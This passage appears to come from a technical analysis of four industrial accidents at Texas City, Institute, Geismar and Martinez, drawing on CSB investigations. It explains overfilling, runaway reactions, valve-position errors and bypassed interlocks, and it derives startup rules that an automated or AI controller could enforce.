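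| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 89 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 122 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 133 ft | 158 ft |

The simple calculation matches well until the furnace has heated the column, then underestimates the level, mostly because it leaves out the liquid's expansion. By CSB's more detailed balance, cold liquid would have reached 143 feet just before the overflow, and heating raised it to 161. The remaining 10 feet may be because the feed averaged a little over 20,000 barrels a day, or because the trays took up some of the space.

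If the outlet had stayed shut, the column would have been full by about two in the afternoon even without heating. The heat determined when it overflowed, but the overflow was inevitable because more liquid was entering the column than leaving it.

The control system had the data for this calculation, but it showed the feed and the outflow on different screens and did not compute the difference. The procedure did not include this step either, and operators' training had not covered how to do it. The outflow meter also wrongly showed more than 4,000 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve. BP confirmed that there was no outflow, since the heat exchanger was not warming the feed. An operator who trusted the meter would still have calculated a rise of 30 feet an hour, in a column that was supposed to hold 6.5 feet of liquid at its base.

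### Eighteen earlier startups

BP's investigators put much of the blame on the crew. BP concluded that following the procedure, though it was out of date, would have prevented the accident. The company's final report again treated failure to follow procedures as a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The causal claim is probably right, because the false level reading never dropped below 78 percent that day, and a control loop aiming for 50 percent would have kept the outlet open despite the bad calibration.

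It is a much weaker explanation of why the crew departed from the procedure. Control-system records cover 19 startups of the column between April 2000 and the day of the explosion. Only one kept both the level within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. In 15 the liquid rose above the instrument's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators often ran the outlet valve in manual, as they did on March 23. In 14 startups the pressure exceeded its alarm setting of 32 psi, and two startups since the start of 2003 probably opened the relief valves. Managers had access to these records but did not investigate any of the earlier startups.

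The operators overfilled the column to keep liquid flowing to the furnace. The level tended to drop sharply when the circulation pumps started and liquid filled the rest of the equipment. If the base of the column ran dry, the furnace would lose its flow, which could damage its tubes or trip an interlock and halt the startup. The crews knew this risk, but their training had not covered the danger of too much liquid. Across the 19 startups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five.

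Managers also certified the startup procedure as current each year, although it did not address the swings in level that operators faced at nearly every startup. They let operators mark any step "not applicable" and use another method without a hazard review. CSB concluded that crews had come to treat the procedure as guidance. Fatigue probably made it harder to notice that this startup was going differently. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was also running two other units.

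Most of the rules broken on March 23 had therefore been broken before without disaster. The crew heated the column at 73°F an hour, faster than the permitted 50°F, but most of the earlier startups had exceeded 100°F an hour. The March 23 startup differed in its liquid level, which CSB found was higher than in any earlier startup, so the surplus of feed over outflow must have been smaller in the earlier ones. An AI controller trained to imitate those 18 startups would learn to overfill the column and run the outlet in manual, because all of them had ended without an explosion, and it would have no example of a surplus large enough to be dangerous.

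### The limits on paper

Several written limits applied to the column, in the startup procedure, the alarm settings and a separate document of safe operating limits.

| Quantity | Written limit | What happened on March 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the base | 50% in the procedure; alarm at 72% | Readings of 78% to 99%; true level up to the top of the column |
| Outlet valve | Automatic, with a 50% target | In manual, with no outflow for over three hours |
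| Heating rate | 50°F an hour | 73°F an hour |
| Temperature of liquid returning from the furnace | 275°F | Up to 307°F |
| Pressure | Alarm at 32 psi; safe operating limit of 70 psi | 33 psi at 12:41 p.m.; 63 psi during the overflow |
| Highest safe level | None | |
| Feed minus outflow | None | |
| Time from feed to outflow | None | |

The document of safe operating limits listed only one limit for this column, a maximum pressure of 70 psi. That figure was out of date, because the refinery had lowered the maximum allowable pressure to 40 psi in 2003. As a result, the recorded pressure never passed the written limit, even when the column overflowed and its relief valves opened. Even the correct limit would have given little warning, because the pressure passed 40 psi only six minutes before the explosion, when liquid was already pouring down the overhead pipe.

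BP had a program for recording departures from the operating envelope, but it included no upper limit on the level in this column. A limit based on the existing instrument would have achieved little. A limit of 100 percent would not have tripped that day, because the submerged instrument read 99 percent at most, and a limit of 72 percent would have duplicated an alarm that had gone off 65 times in 19 startups.

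An interlock that shut off the feed when the level reached a fixed upper limit could have prevented the accident, if the column had had a reliable gauge covering its full height. To that extent, the failure at Texas City was a missing measurement, and a set of fixed limits that included it would have worked. The CSB recommended multiple level instruments, automatic controls and a clear display of the balance between feed and outflow.

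The hazard reviews should have revealed the same gap. BP and Amoco did HAZOPs of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and none identified the risk of an overfilled column sending liquid to the blowdown drum. A separate review of the relief system judged overfilling not credible because the column had a level instrument and an alarm. Neither device was on the refinery's list of safety-critical equipment, so neither received the maintenance that this reasoning depended on.

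### Limiting the surplus

Better level instruments can fail too. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation column during startup. The outlet was closed, and a newly installed level instrument had failed. Comparing feed with outflow is a useful second check because it does not rely on the level instrument, but it does rely on the flow meters, which can also be wrong. In 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a column for several hours with the outlet shut, while the instruments gave false readings for the level, the outlet valve and the outflow.

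Suppose engineers at Texas City had set the largest permitted surplus at 20 feet of liquid in the column, or about 440 barrels. The night crew had already put in 13 feet, so the calculated surplus would have reached the limit about ten minutes after feed resumed at 9:51. Even with the faulty outflow meter, it would have taken 13 minutes, three hours before the overflow. A real limit would probably have to be higher, to allow for the liquid that collects on the trays and fills the rest of the equipment. The count would have to start from an empty column and continue through pauses and shift changes. Both the count and the limit should be in pounds instead of barrels, and the limit should leave enough room for the liquid to expand when heated.

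A deadline for outflow would catch a closed valve sooner. It has to be short enough for the highest feed rate allowed, because at the unit's full 45,000 barrels a day the level would rise 86 feet an hour. It should count only the time when feed is entering, so that a crew can pause safely. The minimum flow that counts as outflow also has to be well above the meter's error. Otherwise, the 4,000 barrels a day that the meter falsely showed would have met the deadline. Temporal logic can express the deadline directly, and can limit the surplus once the control system computes a running total.

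Texas City shows the need for two conditions on filling an empty column. The total liquid fed in since the start, minus the total taken out, must stay below a set amount, and outflow must begin within a set time after feed starts. If either condition fails, the feed must stop.

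## Institute, West Virginia, 2008: a treatment vessel fed out of order

On the night of August 28, 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees. Eight other people reported symptoms of chemical exposure, and the county advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The vessel had been filled to its normal level, unlike the overfilled column at Texas City three years earlier, but operators had put the reactive waste in first and the solvent last. The most detailed account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

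### What the residue treater did

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide, in the solvent methyl isobutyl ketone (MIBK). Adding a second solvent, hexane, made the methomyl crystallize, and centrifuges separated the crystals. Distillation then recovered most of the solvent from the remaining liquid. The waste left at the bottom of the still, called flasher bottoms, contained up to about 22 percent methomyl. Bayer burned this waste in the plant's boilers, but first had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5 percent, partly so that it would not decompose out of control in the fuel tank.

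The residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel normally about half full of liquid at 135°C, broke down the methomyl in the waste. The waste entered at 80°C, cool enough to be stable, and its methomyl decomposed soon after reaching the hot solvent, releasing heat and gas. Some of the heat left with solvent vapor, which a condenser turned back into liquid. A pump circulated the liquid in the vessel through a cooler, which could remove heat fast enough only while the methomyl concentration in the vessel averaged less than about 0.5 percent.

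The startup procedure therefore required operators to fill the vessel to about 30 percent with solvent, start the pump, heat the liquid to 135°C and have a laboratory check a sample for methomyl before they opened the feed valve. Interlocks held the valve shut if the temperature was too low, the pressure too high or the circulation too weak.

### How a cold vessel stores up a reaction

A simple model shows why the waste needed hot solvent. Let F be the methomyl fed per minute, m the unreacted methomyl in the vessel, and k the fraction of it that decomposes each minute. Then

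dm/dt = F − k·m.

In a hot vessel, k is large and m soon settles at F/k. The heat released is proportional to k·m, which equals F, so the feed valve controls the heat. If an operator closes the valve, the reaction slows to a stop as the small remaining stock is used up.

In a cold vessel, k is small, so m grows almost as fast as the feed arrives and the reaction releases little heat. If the liquid later warms up, k rises for all the unreacted material. The reaction heats the liquid, which speeds up the reaction. Cooling can't keep pace because heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains. Closing the feed valve no longer helps, since the unreacted material is already in the vessel.

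A rough calculation shows how much temperature matters. On August 28 the operators fed the treater at about 1.5 gallons a minute, which at the usual 22 percent would bring in 0.33 gallons of methomyl a minute. A half-full treater at 0.5 percent holds about 11 gallons of methomyl, so the methomyl must last only about 34 minutes on average. By a common rule of thumb, reactions halve in speed for every 10°C of cooling, so the average lifetime would be about 48 minutes at 130°C but three days at 65°C. Methomyl may not follow the rule closely, but starting the feed a few degrees below operating temperature is clearly a much smaller departure from normal conditions than starting it cold.

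Running a reactor slightly too cold can be worse than running it much too cold. Steensma and Westerterp (1988), in *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor*, simulated a reactor in which one ingredient is fed gradually into another. With coolant at about 41°C or above, the reaction kept pace with the feed. At about 27°C, the ingredients accumulated and then reacted almost all at once, raising the temperature by nearly 122°C. At 22°C or below, the reaction never accelerated, which would leave the reactor full of unreacted material.

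AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes a 1996 accident at a British dye factory. A batch overheated while operators were adding an acid, so they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25°C, below its permitted range of 30 to 40°C, and resumed feeding. About 30 percent of the acid probably built up unreacted, and the reactor exploded. Later simulations suggested that the buildup alone might not have been enough to cause the explosion, and that a steam leak or another heat source may have triggered it.

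### The restart

Bayer had shut down the methomyl unit for several months to replace its Honeywell control system with one from Siemens. It also replaced the corroded residue treater with a stainless steel vessel of the same design. CSB concluded that this replacement played no part in the explosion. Before restarting the unit, the crew flushed most of it with solvent but skipped the solvent run on the treater, which would have filled and heated the vessel and tested its instruments. Staff could not tell investigators who had decided to skip it.

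The feed also contained far too much methomyl. A missing valve on one solvent line and a broken cooling-water valve had left too much MIBK in the crystallizers, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. When operators opened the centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor was not making methomyl, but it was passing through to the still, where its concentration reached as much as 40 percent. Four laboratory samples taken upstream of the still had shown methomyl well over the limit, but the crew did not review the results.

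Meanwhile the unit was running short of fresh solvent, so the crew needed the recovery system, whose last step was the treater. At about 4 a.m. on August 28, the operator at the control board opened the feed valve by hand. According to preliminary findings in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion at Bayer CropScience, LP* (2009), the treater's level read zero at that time and its temperature read 40°C. Operators had bypassed the low-temperature interlock, and programmers working on the new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed.

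At the 6 a.m. shift change, nobody mentioned that the treater was in use. The day shift's outside operator believed it was empty and did not take the daily sample. By 6:14 p.m., when an operator started the circulation pump, the treater held about 1,300 gallons, roughly 14 hours' worth of feed. Operators then added MIBK at 80°C, which brought the level to about half full.

The board operator set the temperature control to automatic heating. A closed valve was blocking steam to the heater, but a meter wrongly showed it flowing. From 6:38 p.m. the temperature rose steadily by about 0.6°F a minute, much as the operator expected in a normal startup. The heat was coming from the methomyl and from MSAO, a leftover ingredient that starts to decompose at a lower temperature than methomyl does. Operators' training had not covered the danger from MSAO.

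When the control system began to switch from heating to cooling at 10:21 p.m., a programming error caused it to close both circulation valves. Within three minutes the liquid was at 141°C and warming by more than two degrees a minute. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The board operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault in the old treater, and sent two colleagues to check, but the new vent had not been in use long enough to clog. At 10:33 the vessel burst and sprayed out about 2,200 gallons of solvent and waste, which caught fire immediately. One of the two men died at the scene and the other died 41 days later.

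Flying debris also hit the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank stood about 70 feet away and was undamaged.

### Ordinary readings, dangerous contents

The temperature was below the normal minimum for most of the day, as it is in every startup until the solvent is hot. The readings did not show whether the liquid being warmed was solvent or waste.

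| Condition | Level | Temperature | Methomyl in the liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct startup, before feeding | About 30% | Rising to 135°C | Below 0.5% |
| August 28, 6:14 p.m. | About 30% | 60–65°C | Up to about 40% |
| Normal running | About 50% | About 135°C | Below 0.5% |
| August 28, about 10:20 p.m. | Just over 50% | About 140°C | Not measured |

At 6:14 p.m. the pressure was steady at 22 psi, in a vessel built for 50 psi. Four hours later the level and temperature were close to their normal running values, and the temperature was still below its safe operating limit of 155°C. If someone had switched the low-temperature interlock back on at that point, it would have allowed more feed.

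CSB cites an estimate that the treater held at least 40 percent methomyl just before the runaway began. The late addition of solvent should have diluted it to somewhat less than 30 percent, so the estimate may describe the liquid before the solvent was added. Both figures are far above the relief system's design assumption of less than 2 percent, or 280 pounds of methomyl. CSB and Bayer both concluded that the cooler could not have stopped the reaction even with full circulation. Earlier in the evening, adding plenty of cold solvent might have helped if anyone had known what was in the vessel. The treater's own cooler would not have helped then, because its water was at 80°C, warmer than the liquid.

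The written procedure did take the vessel's history into account. If the vessel cooled below 130°C for any reason, operators had to sample it before reheating, because heating liquid with more than 1.3 percent methomyl could cause a runaway reaction. Following that rule on August 28 would probably have revealed the danger before anyone tried to heat the vessel. But operators had to remember the rule, and many told investigators that they did not use the procedure, which was part of a manual of more than 1,000 pages.

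### A condition the plant could not meet

Operators had a practical reason for bypassing the temperature interlock. Engineers first set the minimum at 85°C. When the methomyl did not break down well enough, they raised the minimum to 135°C and added a heater. More than one board operator said that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators therefore routinely opened the feed 5 to 10 degrees below the minimum and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This worked in a vessel already full of hot solvent, so they came to see the interlock as an obstacle to starting up.

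Accounts differ on how much managers knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* (2009) reports that Bresland told Congress the bypassing was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew of it. The final report says managers were so far removed from operations that they were unaware of it. *United States of America v. Bayer CropScience LP* (2016), the ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia approved Bayer's settlement with the government, attributes the overrides to an apparent effort to speed up heating. That may explain the decision to hurry on August 28, but the weak heater is a better explanation for the longstanding bypassing.

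In the unit's 2005 HAZOP, the team considered a runaway in the treater but assumed that the temperature interlock would work and that operators would follow the procedure. The team also noted that operators could make unauthorized changes to the old control system, but did not recommend restricting their access. It covered 37 sections of the plant in 12 meeting days of about six hours each, or less than two hours per section. An explosion in the same unit had killed a worker in 1993, and investigators later asked the plant's previous owner to revise its rules for bypassing interlocks during startup.

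### Handing a startup to a new controller

The operators at Institute were experienced, but they were running the methomyl unit with a control system they had never used on it. An AI controller taking over a startup would face several of the same problems.

The new control system showed pictures of the equipment instead of rows of numbers, and operators could change only one setting at a time. Some tasks needed three of the five process screens, and the overview screens that operators had asked for were not ready. Some units of measurement had also changed, and the crew did not have all the conversion charts. One operator said of setting the solvent ratio, "we were pretty much guessing." Software can also get a setting wrong if it receives gallons where it expects a percentage, so engineers need to check every input and its units against the plant before the first startup.

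The false steam reading and the faulty switch from heating to cooling both occurred in equipment that the skipped solvent run should have tested. Plants should likewise test a new controller on the whole sequence with a harmless liquid, including the changes between steps. In its digest on startups and shutdowns, the CSB advises plants to calibrate and test new computer controls before using them in a startup.

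When Bayer installed the same control system on the neighboring Larvin unit in 2007, operators had four formal training sessions and practiced on a simulator. Managers decided that the methomyl unit did not need the same training because the operators had become proficient on Larvin. But methomyl was harder to control, and practice on its new console was optional. Similarly, an AI controller's good record on one unit is weak evidence that it can start up another.

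The pre-startup safety review should have caught most of these problems, but it was poorly done. Reviewers ticked "yes" when asked whether the operating procedures were adequate, although the procedure in use was an unapproved draft without instructions for the new system. They answered "no" when asked whether the startup had enough technical support, but set no date for fixing this. They also marked equipment checks as complete while one valve was missing and another was broken. The unit's technical advisor had gone home after a ten-hour day, before the explosion.

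The review also missed the interlock that the programmers had left bypassed. A new controller inherits any bypasses its installers leave in place, so someone must list and clear them before handing over the plant. The controller should also be unable to add bypasses of its own. At Institute, supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in during startups, so anyone at the console could override a safety function that was supposed to require a password.

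### Feed last

Enforcing the right order would not have corrected the concentrated feed. At 40 percent methomyl, the waste would have released nearly twice the usual heat, possibly more than the cooler could remove. But little methomyl would have built up in a hot, well-mixed vessel, and closing the feed valve would have stopped most of the heating within an hour or two. The plant still needed a quick way to measure the feed, because it had no sampling point for the flasher bottoms and laboratory results took more than an hour.

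A level sensor gives the same reading for solvent and waste, so the controller must also track how the liquid got there. It should treat the level reading as solvent only if a sample has shown the vessel to be clean and the feed valve has stayed shut since. If feed enters a cold vessel, heating must wait for a new sample. Engineers also have to confirm that the heater can reach the required temperature. If it can't, the startup will stall and people will again look for a way around the rule.

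The requirement from Institute is that the feed valve must stay shut until the treater holds enough clean solvent, the pump is circulating it, and the solvent has reached the set minimum temperature. Neither an operator nor a controller may bypass these conditions during startup.

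## Geismar, 2013, and Martinez, 2023: heating equipment brought into service

The accidents at Texas City and Institute began with what operators put into a vessel, but two later ones began when people heated equipment whose valves were in the wrong position for heating. On June 13, 2013, a heat exchanger burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two employees. On November 19, 2023, a furnace tube burst at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, and burned a worker over more than 80 percent of his body.

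The Geismar crew was considering a switch from one heat exchanger to its spare. Equipment switching triggered 9 of the 100 large losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied. The rest of the plant keeps running during a switch, so it can appear to be in steady state from the control room while someone outside opens valves by hand on equipment that may have stood idle for months.

### Two reboilers under one column

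The Geismar column separated propylene from propane. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes the two heat exchangers, called reboilers, that heated the column by boiling liquid from its bottom. In each, hot water ran through 3,020 tubes, and propane surrounded the tubes inside a steel shell about 18 feet long and 5 feet across. The same water cooled gases from the plant's furnaces by direct contact and picked up an oily tar that slowly fouled the tubes.

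In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time. No valves separated their shells from the column, so the relief valve at the top of the column protected the column and both shells. However, crews had to shut down the column to clean a reboiler. In 2001 Williams installed valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was being cleaned or on standby. Closing a reboiler's valves also cut its shell off from the relief valve.

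Workers finished maintenance on reboiler B in February 2012. They filled its shell with nitrogen at about 50 psi and left it on standby, with one closed valve on the inlet and one on the outlet. Liquid propane got in during the next 16 months, but CSB could not establish how. In tests after the accident, the valves leaked no more than the industry standard allows. Leakage probably let in some of the propane, but most of it may have entered another way, such as through a valve opened by mistake. The shell had no pressure gauge. A gauge would have read at least 124 psi instead of 50, which would have suggested that propane had entered.

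On the morning of June 13, the plant manager noticed that the water flow through reboiler A had been falling for a day. An operations supervisor went to look for the cause and told colleagues that reboiler A might be fouled and they might have to switch to reboiler B. He tried to discuss this with the operations manager, who was not available, and went back to the unit. At 8:33 the water flow jumped, probably because he opened the hot-water valves on reboiler B. Investigators could not determine why he would have done so. The valves on the propane side were still closed, and about three minutes later reboiler B's shell burst.

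The propane was far above its normal boiling point of about −43°F, so when the shell split open it vaporized explosively and ignited. An operator died at the scene and the supervisor the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, all but three of them contractors working on an expansion of the plant.

### How warming bursts a closed vessel

A closed vessel of liquid propane usually has some vapor above the liquid. As the liquid warms and expands, some of the vapor condenses, which leaves room for the liquid, and the pressure follows propane's boiling curve. At the water's temperature of 187°F, the pressure would have reached about 496 psi. That is well above the shell's maximum working pressure of 300 psi, but below the 674 to 1,212 psi at which it probably failed, according to an analysis for CSB.

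The pressure rises much faster once liquid fills the whole vessel. Then the only room for expansion comes from squeezing the liquid itself and stretching the steel. Investigators used a standard formula, which can be written as

P₂ = P₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (α − β) / (χ + k).

Here P₁ and T₁ are the starting pressure and temperature, and P₂ and T₂ are the final ones. For each degree of warming, the liquid's volume would grow by a fraction α and the shell's by a much smaller fraction β. For each psi of added pressure, the liquid shrinks by a fraction χ and the shell stretches by a fraction k. Liquids are hard to compress and steel is hard to stretch, so χ and k are tiny and the pressure rise is large.

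For a shell already full at 77°F and heated to 187°F, the formula gives about 5,000 psi. Starting from 124 psi, the average rise is

(5,000 − 124) / (187 − 77) ≈ 44 psi per °F.

At that rate, a full shell would exceed its working pressure after 4 degrees of warming and reach the estimated failure range after 12 to 25 degrees. The rate is only an average, because propane expands more per degree and compresses more easily as it warms.

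The shell could have been only partly full at the start, because the propane mixture expands as it warms. A cubic foot of the mixture weighs 30.89 pounds at 77°F but only 20.22 pounds at 187°F, the temperature of the water. Liquid that occupied 65.5 percent of the shell at 77°F (20.22/30.89) would therefore fill it completely at 187°F. CSB concluded that reboiler B was between 65.5 and 100 percent full at the start.

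### Five reviews at Geismar

Williams or its contractors reviewed the new valves five times before the accident. Two of the reviews identified the hazard.

| Review | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, review of the valve installation | The valves did not need to be locked open, and existing procedures were adequate | No added protection |
| 2001, hazard review | Closing the valves at the wrong time would cause a minor upset | A recommendation to correct a drawing |
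| 2006, hazard review | The reboilers might lack pressure relief, so at least one valve on each should be locked open | Williams locked open a valve on the running reboiler only |
| 2008, contractor's study of relief valves | The reboilers had no protection unless their valves were locked open | Williams relied on its plan from 2006 |
| 2011, hazard review | Valves on both reboilers were locked open, and overpressure was "improbable" | A note on a drawing |

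Williams began the first review after the plant was running with the new valves, so it could not have prevented anything before startup. The 2006 team came closest to solving the problem, but its leader wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at once. Locking a valve open causes no trouble on a running reboiler, but it lets the shell of a standby reboiler fill with propane. Idle equipment is not usually left that way, which may be why staff locked open only the valve on the running reboiler. They marked the recommendation complete in January 2010, and the 2011 team accepted that record without checking the valves.

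The 2006 team had identified the right hazard but assigned it to the wrong operating mode. Some staff may also have thought that a standby reboiler was out of service and needed no pressure relief. After the accident, Williams defined standby equipment as ready for use and requiring pressure relief, and out-of-service equipment as isolated and empty. CSB found that the American Petroleum Institute's standard on pressure relief defined neither term, and recommended adding both definitions.

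Williams also had no procedure for switching these reboilers. Its general procedure for starting reboilers dated from 1996 and assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, but here the propane was in the shell. A specific procedure should have told operators to open the propane valves before the hot-water valves. That order would have connected the shell to the column and its relief valve before any heat reached it.

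The company has since put a relief valve on each shell. This fixed pressure limit, built into the hardware, would probably have prevented the rupture whatever sequence the supervisor followed. A relief valve is also more dependable than a locked valve, since the failure rates assumed in industry guidance are about once in 100 demands for a relief valve and once in 10 for a locked valve.

### The way around the Martinez furnace

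At Martinez, Marathon had converted part of an oil refinery to make diesel from fats and vegetable oils, and the unit was starting up for the first time since the conversion. Its furnace, or fired heater, had 11 burners in the floor and warmed a mixture of recycled diesel and hydrogen on the way to a reactor. The liquid also cooled the tubes it flowed through, so an interlock was supposed to shut off the burners if the flow fell too low. The interlock did not shut them off, and CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) explains why.

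The startup procedure called for warming the unit with hydrogen alone, sent to the furnace through a separate startup line. Two manual valves, A and B, led from this line toward the furnace, and opening either one would have been enough. Somebody opened both, which did no harm while only hydrogen was flowing. When it was time to send diesel to the furnace, the crew closed valve A but left B open. Much of the diesel then ran backward through the startup line and reached the reactor without passing through the furnace.

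The flow meters connected to the interlock were upstream of the point where the diesel branched off, so they continued to show enough flow. The startup line's meter could not register reverse flow, so it read zero, as the crew expected at that stage. A zero reading there should also have shut down the furnace, but the interlock for this was disabled, probably because the line was not supposed to carry hydrogen by then. Neither valve A nor valve B had a sensor to report its position to the control room.

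The first diversion occurred on November 11. Some tube temperatures passed their alarm setting of 790°F and reached about 900°F. Control room operators asked for an infrared scan to check the readings, but the supervisor scanned the outside of the furnace instead of the tubes inside. His readings were 300 to 400 degrees lower, which led the control room operator to think the tubes were cooler than the display showed. Several hours later, a fire elsewhere in the unit forced a shutdown. That evening, technical staff heard the scan results, reviewed the data and concluded the temperature sensors on the tubes might have failed. After several days of repairs, the crew began another startup without checking the position of every valve.

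### The last two hours

At about 10:25 p.m. on November 18, operators again routed diesel to the furnace, closed valve A and left valve B open. Twenty minutes later an interlock detected the loss of a burner flame and shut the furnace down. The crew waited for the timed purge to finish, relit the furnace at about 11:15 and put four burners into service. Two of them had metal plates covering their air inlets. Workers had fitted plates to idle burners the day before to reduce pollution from excess air, and the lighting procedure had no step for removing them.

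Without enough air at the burners, some fuel probably rose unburned and ignited around the upper tubes, which is called afterburning. Those tubes passed their alarm setting at about 11:30 p.m. Operators responded by sending more diesel, which would have cooled the tubes had it flowed through them, but it also went around the furnace. By 12:20 a.m., nine of the furnace's 13 temperature indicators were in alarm, and two tube readings had passed 1,700°F, well above the tubes' design limit of 1,120°F.

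Control room staff could have shut down the whole furnace remotely. Instead, they asked a field operator to turn off individual burners, which he could do only while standing next to the furnace. He had just shut off the second burner when a tube burst at 12:21. Burning diesel and hydrogen escaped from the furnace and engulfed him. He was in critical condition for more than six months, and surgeons amputated parts of all ten fingers. Marathon estimated the property damage at $350 million.

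CSB attributed the overheating to both the open valve and the covered burners. On November 11, before anyone had fitted the cover plates, the diversion lasted several hours and the hottest tubes stayed more than 200 degrees below their design limit. This suggests the diversion alone might not have burst a tube. But the hydrogen flows and the combination of burners were also different on the day of the rupture, so the comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed.

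### Readings that did not fit together

The control room had one strong clue that diesel was bypassing the furnace. Operators and the night-shift engineer noticed that the temperature at the furnace outlet had risen, but the temperature at the reactor inlet had not. If a fraction f of the reactor's feed comes through the furnace at temperature T₁ and the rest arrives by another route at T₂, the mixture is at roughly

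f·T₁ + (1 − f)·T₂.

Raising the furnace outlet by 100 degrees should then raise the reactor inlet by about 100·f degrees, so an inlet temperature that barely changes is a sign that f is small. As with feed and outflow at Texas City, operators could have found the clue by comparing two readings that the control room already had. LyondellBasell, which also had a furnace incident with bypassed flow, later added an alarm that compares the temperature leaving each set of tubes with the temperature of the combined stream.

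A fixed limit on tube temperature could also have prevented the rupture. Marathon instructed operators to troubleshoot tube temperature alarms by adjusting the flow, the air and the burners, but it set no temperature at which they had to shut down. If the company had required a shutdown at 1,100°F, the crew would have had to act by 11:45 p.m., 36 minutes before the tube burst.

Marathon had a mandatory shutdown limit on the temperature of the fluid leaving the tubes, also 1,100°F, but the fluid never reached it. CSB calculated that the company's standard called for a limit of 865°F. After the accident Marathon lowered the limit to 850°F, which would have given less than two minutes' warning that night. When little fluid is moving through a tube, the fluid's outlet temperature is a poor guide to how hot the metal is. Pressure was no better as a warning, because the steel had lost its strength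 and the tube burst at a little over 600 psi, below its design pressure of 975 psi.

### Why nobody knew about valve B

A check on October 29 recorded valve B as closed. The record may have been right at the time, but someone had probably opened the valve by November 11. Investigators found no data showing when. Employees said that Marathon managers without operator training sometimes moved valves themselves.

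The two valves also confused operators. In the old refinery, operators had used only valve A, at ground level, and called it the Taylor Bypass Valve. Valve B was on a raised platform and had no name. Marathon kept valve B during the conversion, although it had no design purpose, and added a chain so that operators could turn it from the ground. The procedure still mentioned only one Taylor Bypass Valve. An employee said that about half the new field operators thought this meant valve A and half thought it meant valve B. Operators labeled the valves A and B shortly before the startup, partly because they feared somebody would open one and forget it.

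In 2022, Marathon's hazard review team considered what would happen if either valve was open by mistake. The team expected hydrogen to flow toward the furnace and saw no danger, but it had no calculation of the flow direction. Even after the accident, Marathon's first simplified flow model failed to predict that most of the diesel would bypass the furnace. The model gave the right result only after engineers added the heights of the pipes. A verifier using the first model could have approved a startup with valve B open.

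Marathon had a similar failure during a 2018 startup at its Detroit refinery. Operators opened bypass valves around a furnace as the procedure required, but the procedure had no step for closing them. The flow meter there was also upstream of the bypass. The furnace overheated and was damaged, but no tube burst. Marathon's investigators recommended an interlock that would block startup until someone confirmed that the bypasses were closed.

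Marathon then asked all its refineries to look for furnaces with the same weakness. Staff at Martinez surveyed 41 furnaces and found 14 with bypasses, but did not include the furnace that later failed among the 14. They probably did not think of its startup line as a bypass, because the line's purpose was to carry hydrogen toward the furnace.

Since the accident, Marathon has removed valve B, fitted a position sensor to valve A and installed check valves to stop reverse flow. The new procedure requires the crew to shut down the furnace before changing from the startup route to the normal one. The CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025-70* (2025) records that the board accepted the plant's new safeguards against afterburning in July 2025.

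Furnaces have also failed at companies other than Marathon. CSB's incident summaries include a fired-heater fire in Texas in July 2024, during a restart after Hurricane Beryl. CSB's Martinez report lists seven other furnace tube ruptures reported between 2020 and 2024. Most occurred during startup, abnormal operation or emergency shutdown, and overheating caused at least five.

### What the control room could see

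| | Geismar | Martinez |
|---|---|---|
| Valves in the wrong position | Propane valves on the standby reboiler, closed | Valve B on the startup line, open |
| How people operated them | By hand | By hand, using a chain |
| What the instruments showed | A sudden rise in hot-water flow | Enough diesel flow, no flow in the startup line, and very hot tubes |
| What no instrument showed | Propane and rising pressure in the shell | Valve B's position and the flow through the tubes |
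| Time from applying heat to rupture | About 3 minutes | About 65 minutes after relighting |

The Martinez crew had time to act on the warnings, but the Geismar crew had almost no time. No control system, AI or otherwise, could have held back the hot water at Geismar, because the supervisor opened those valves by hand. Preventing that step requires a physical lock that keeps the hot-water valves closed until the propane valves are open, or a procedure that people follow.

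At Martinez, an AI controller with the same instruments might well have made the operators' mistake. Sending more diesel is a reasonable response to hot tubes when the meters show that diesel is reaching them. To avoid the mistake, the controller would need the position of valve B, either from a sensor or from a person who had just checked it. Without that information, it could not enforce a rule about the valve.

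A confirmation also has to be recent. The October 29 check was of little use three weeks later, after a shutdown, a repair and many valve movements. A confirmation should expire whenever the unit shuts down or anyone works on the relevant piping, and the crew should repeat the check just before applying heat.

The definition of an open path depends on the equipment. A reboiler shell needs an open connection to a relief valve before hot water enters. A relief valve would not have prevented the Martinez tube failure, because heat caused the tube to fail at a pressure it could normally withstand. A furnace needs flow through its tubes, confirmed by a meter with no open branch between it and the furnace. The covered burners need a separate rule that nobody lights a burner until its air inlet is clear.

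Nobody may apply heat until they have confirmed an open path for flow or relief, whichever the equipment needs. The heat must stop if that path closes or they can no longer confirm that it is open.

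## Torrance, 2015, and Superior, 2018: catalytic crackers on standby and in shutdown

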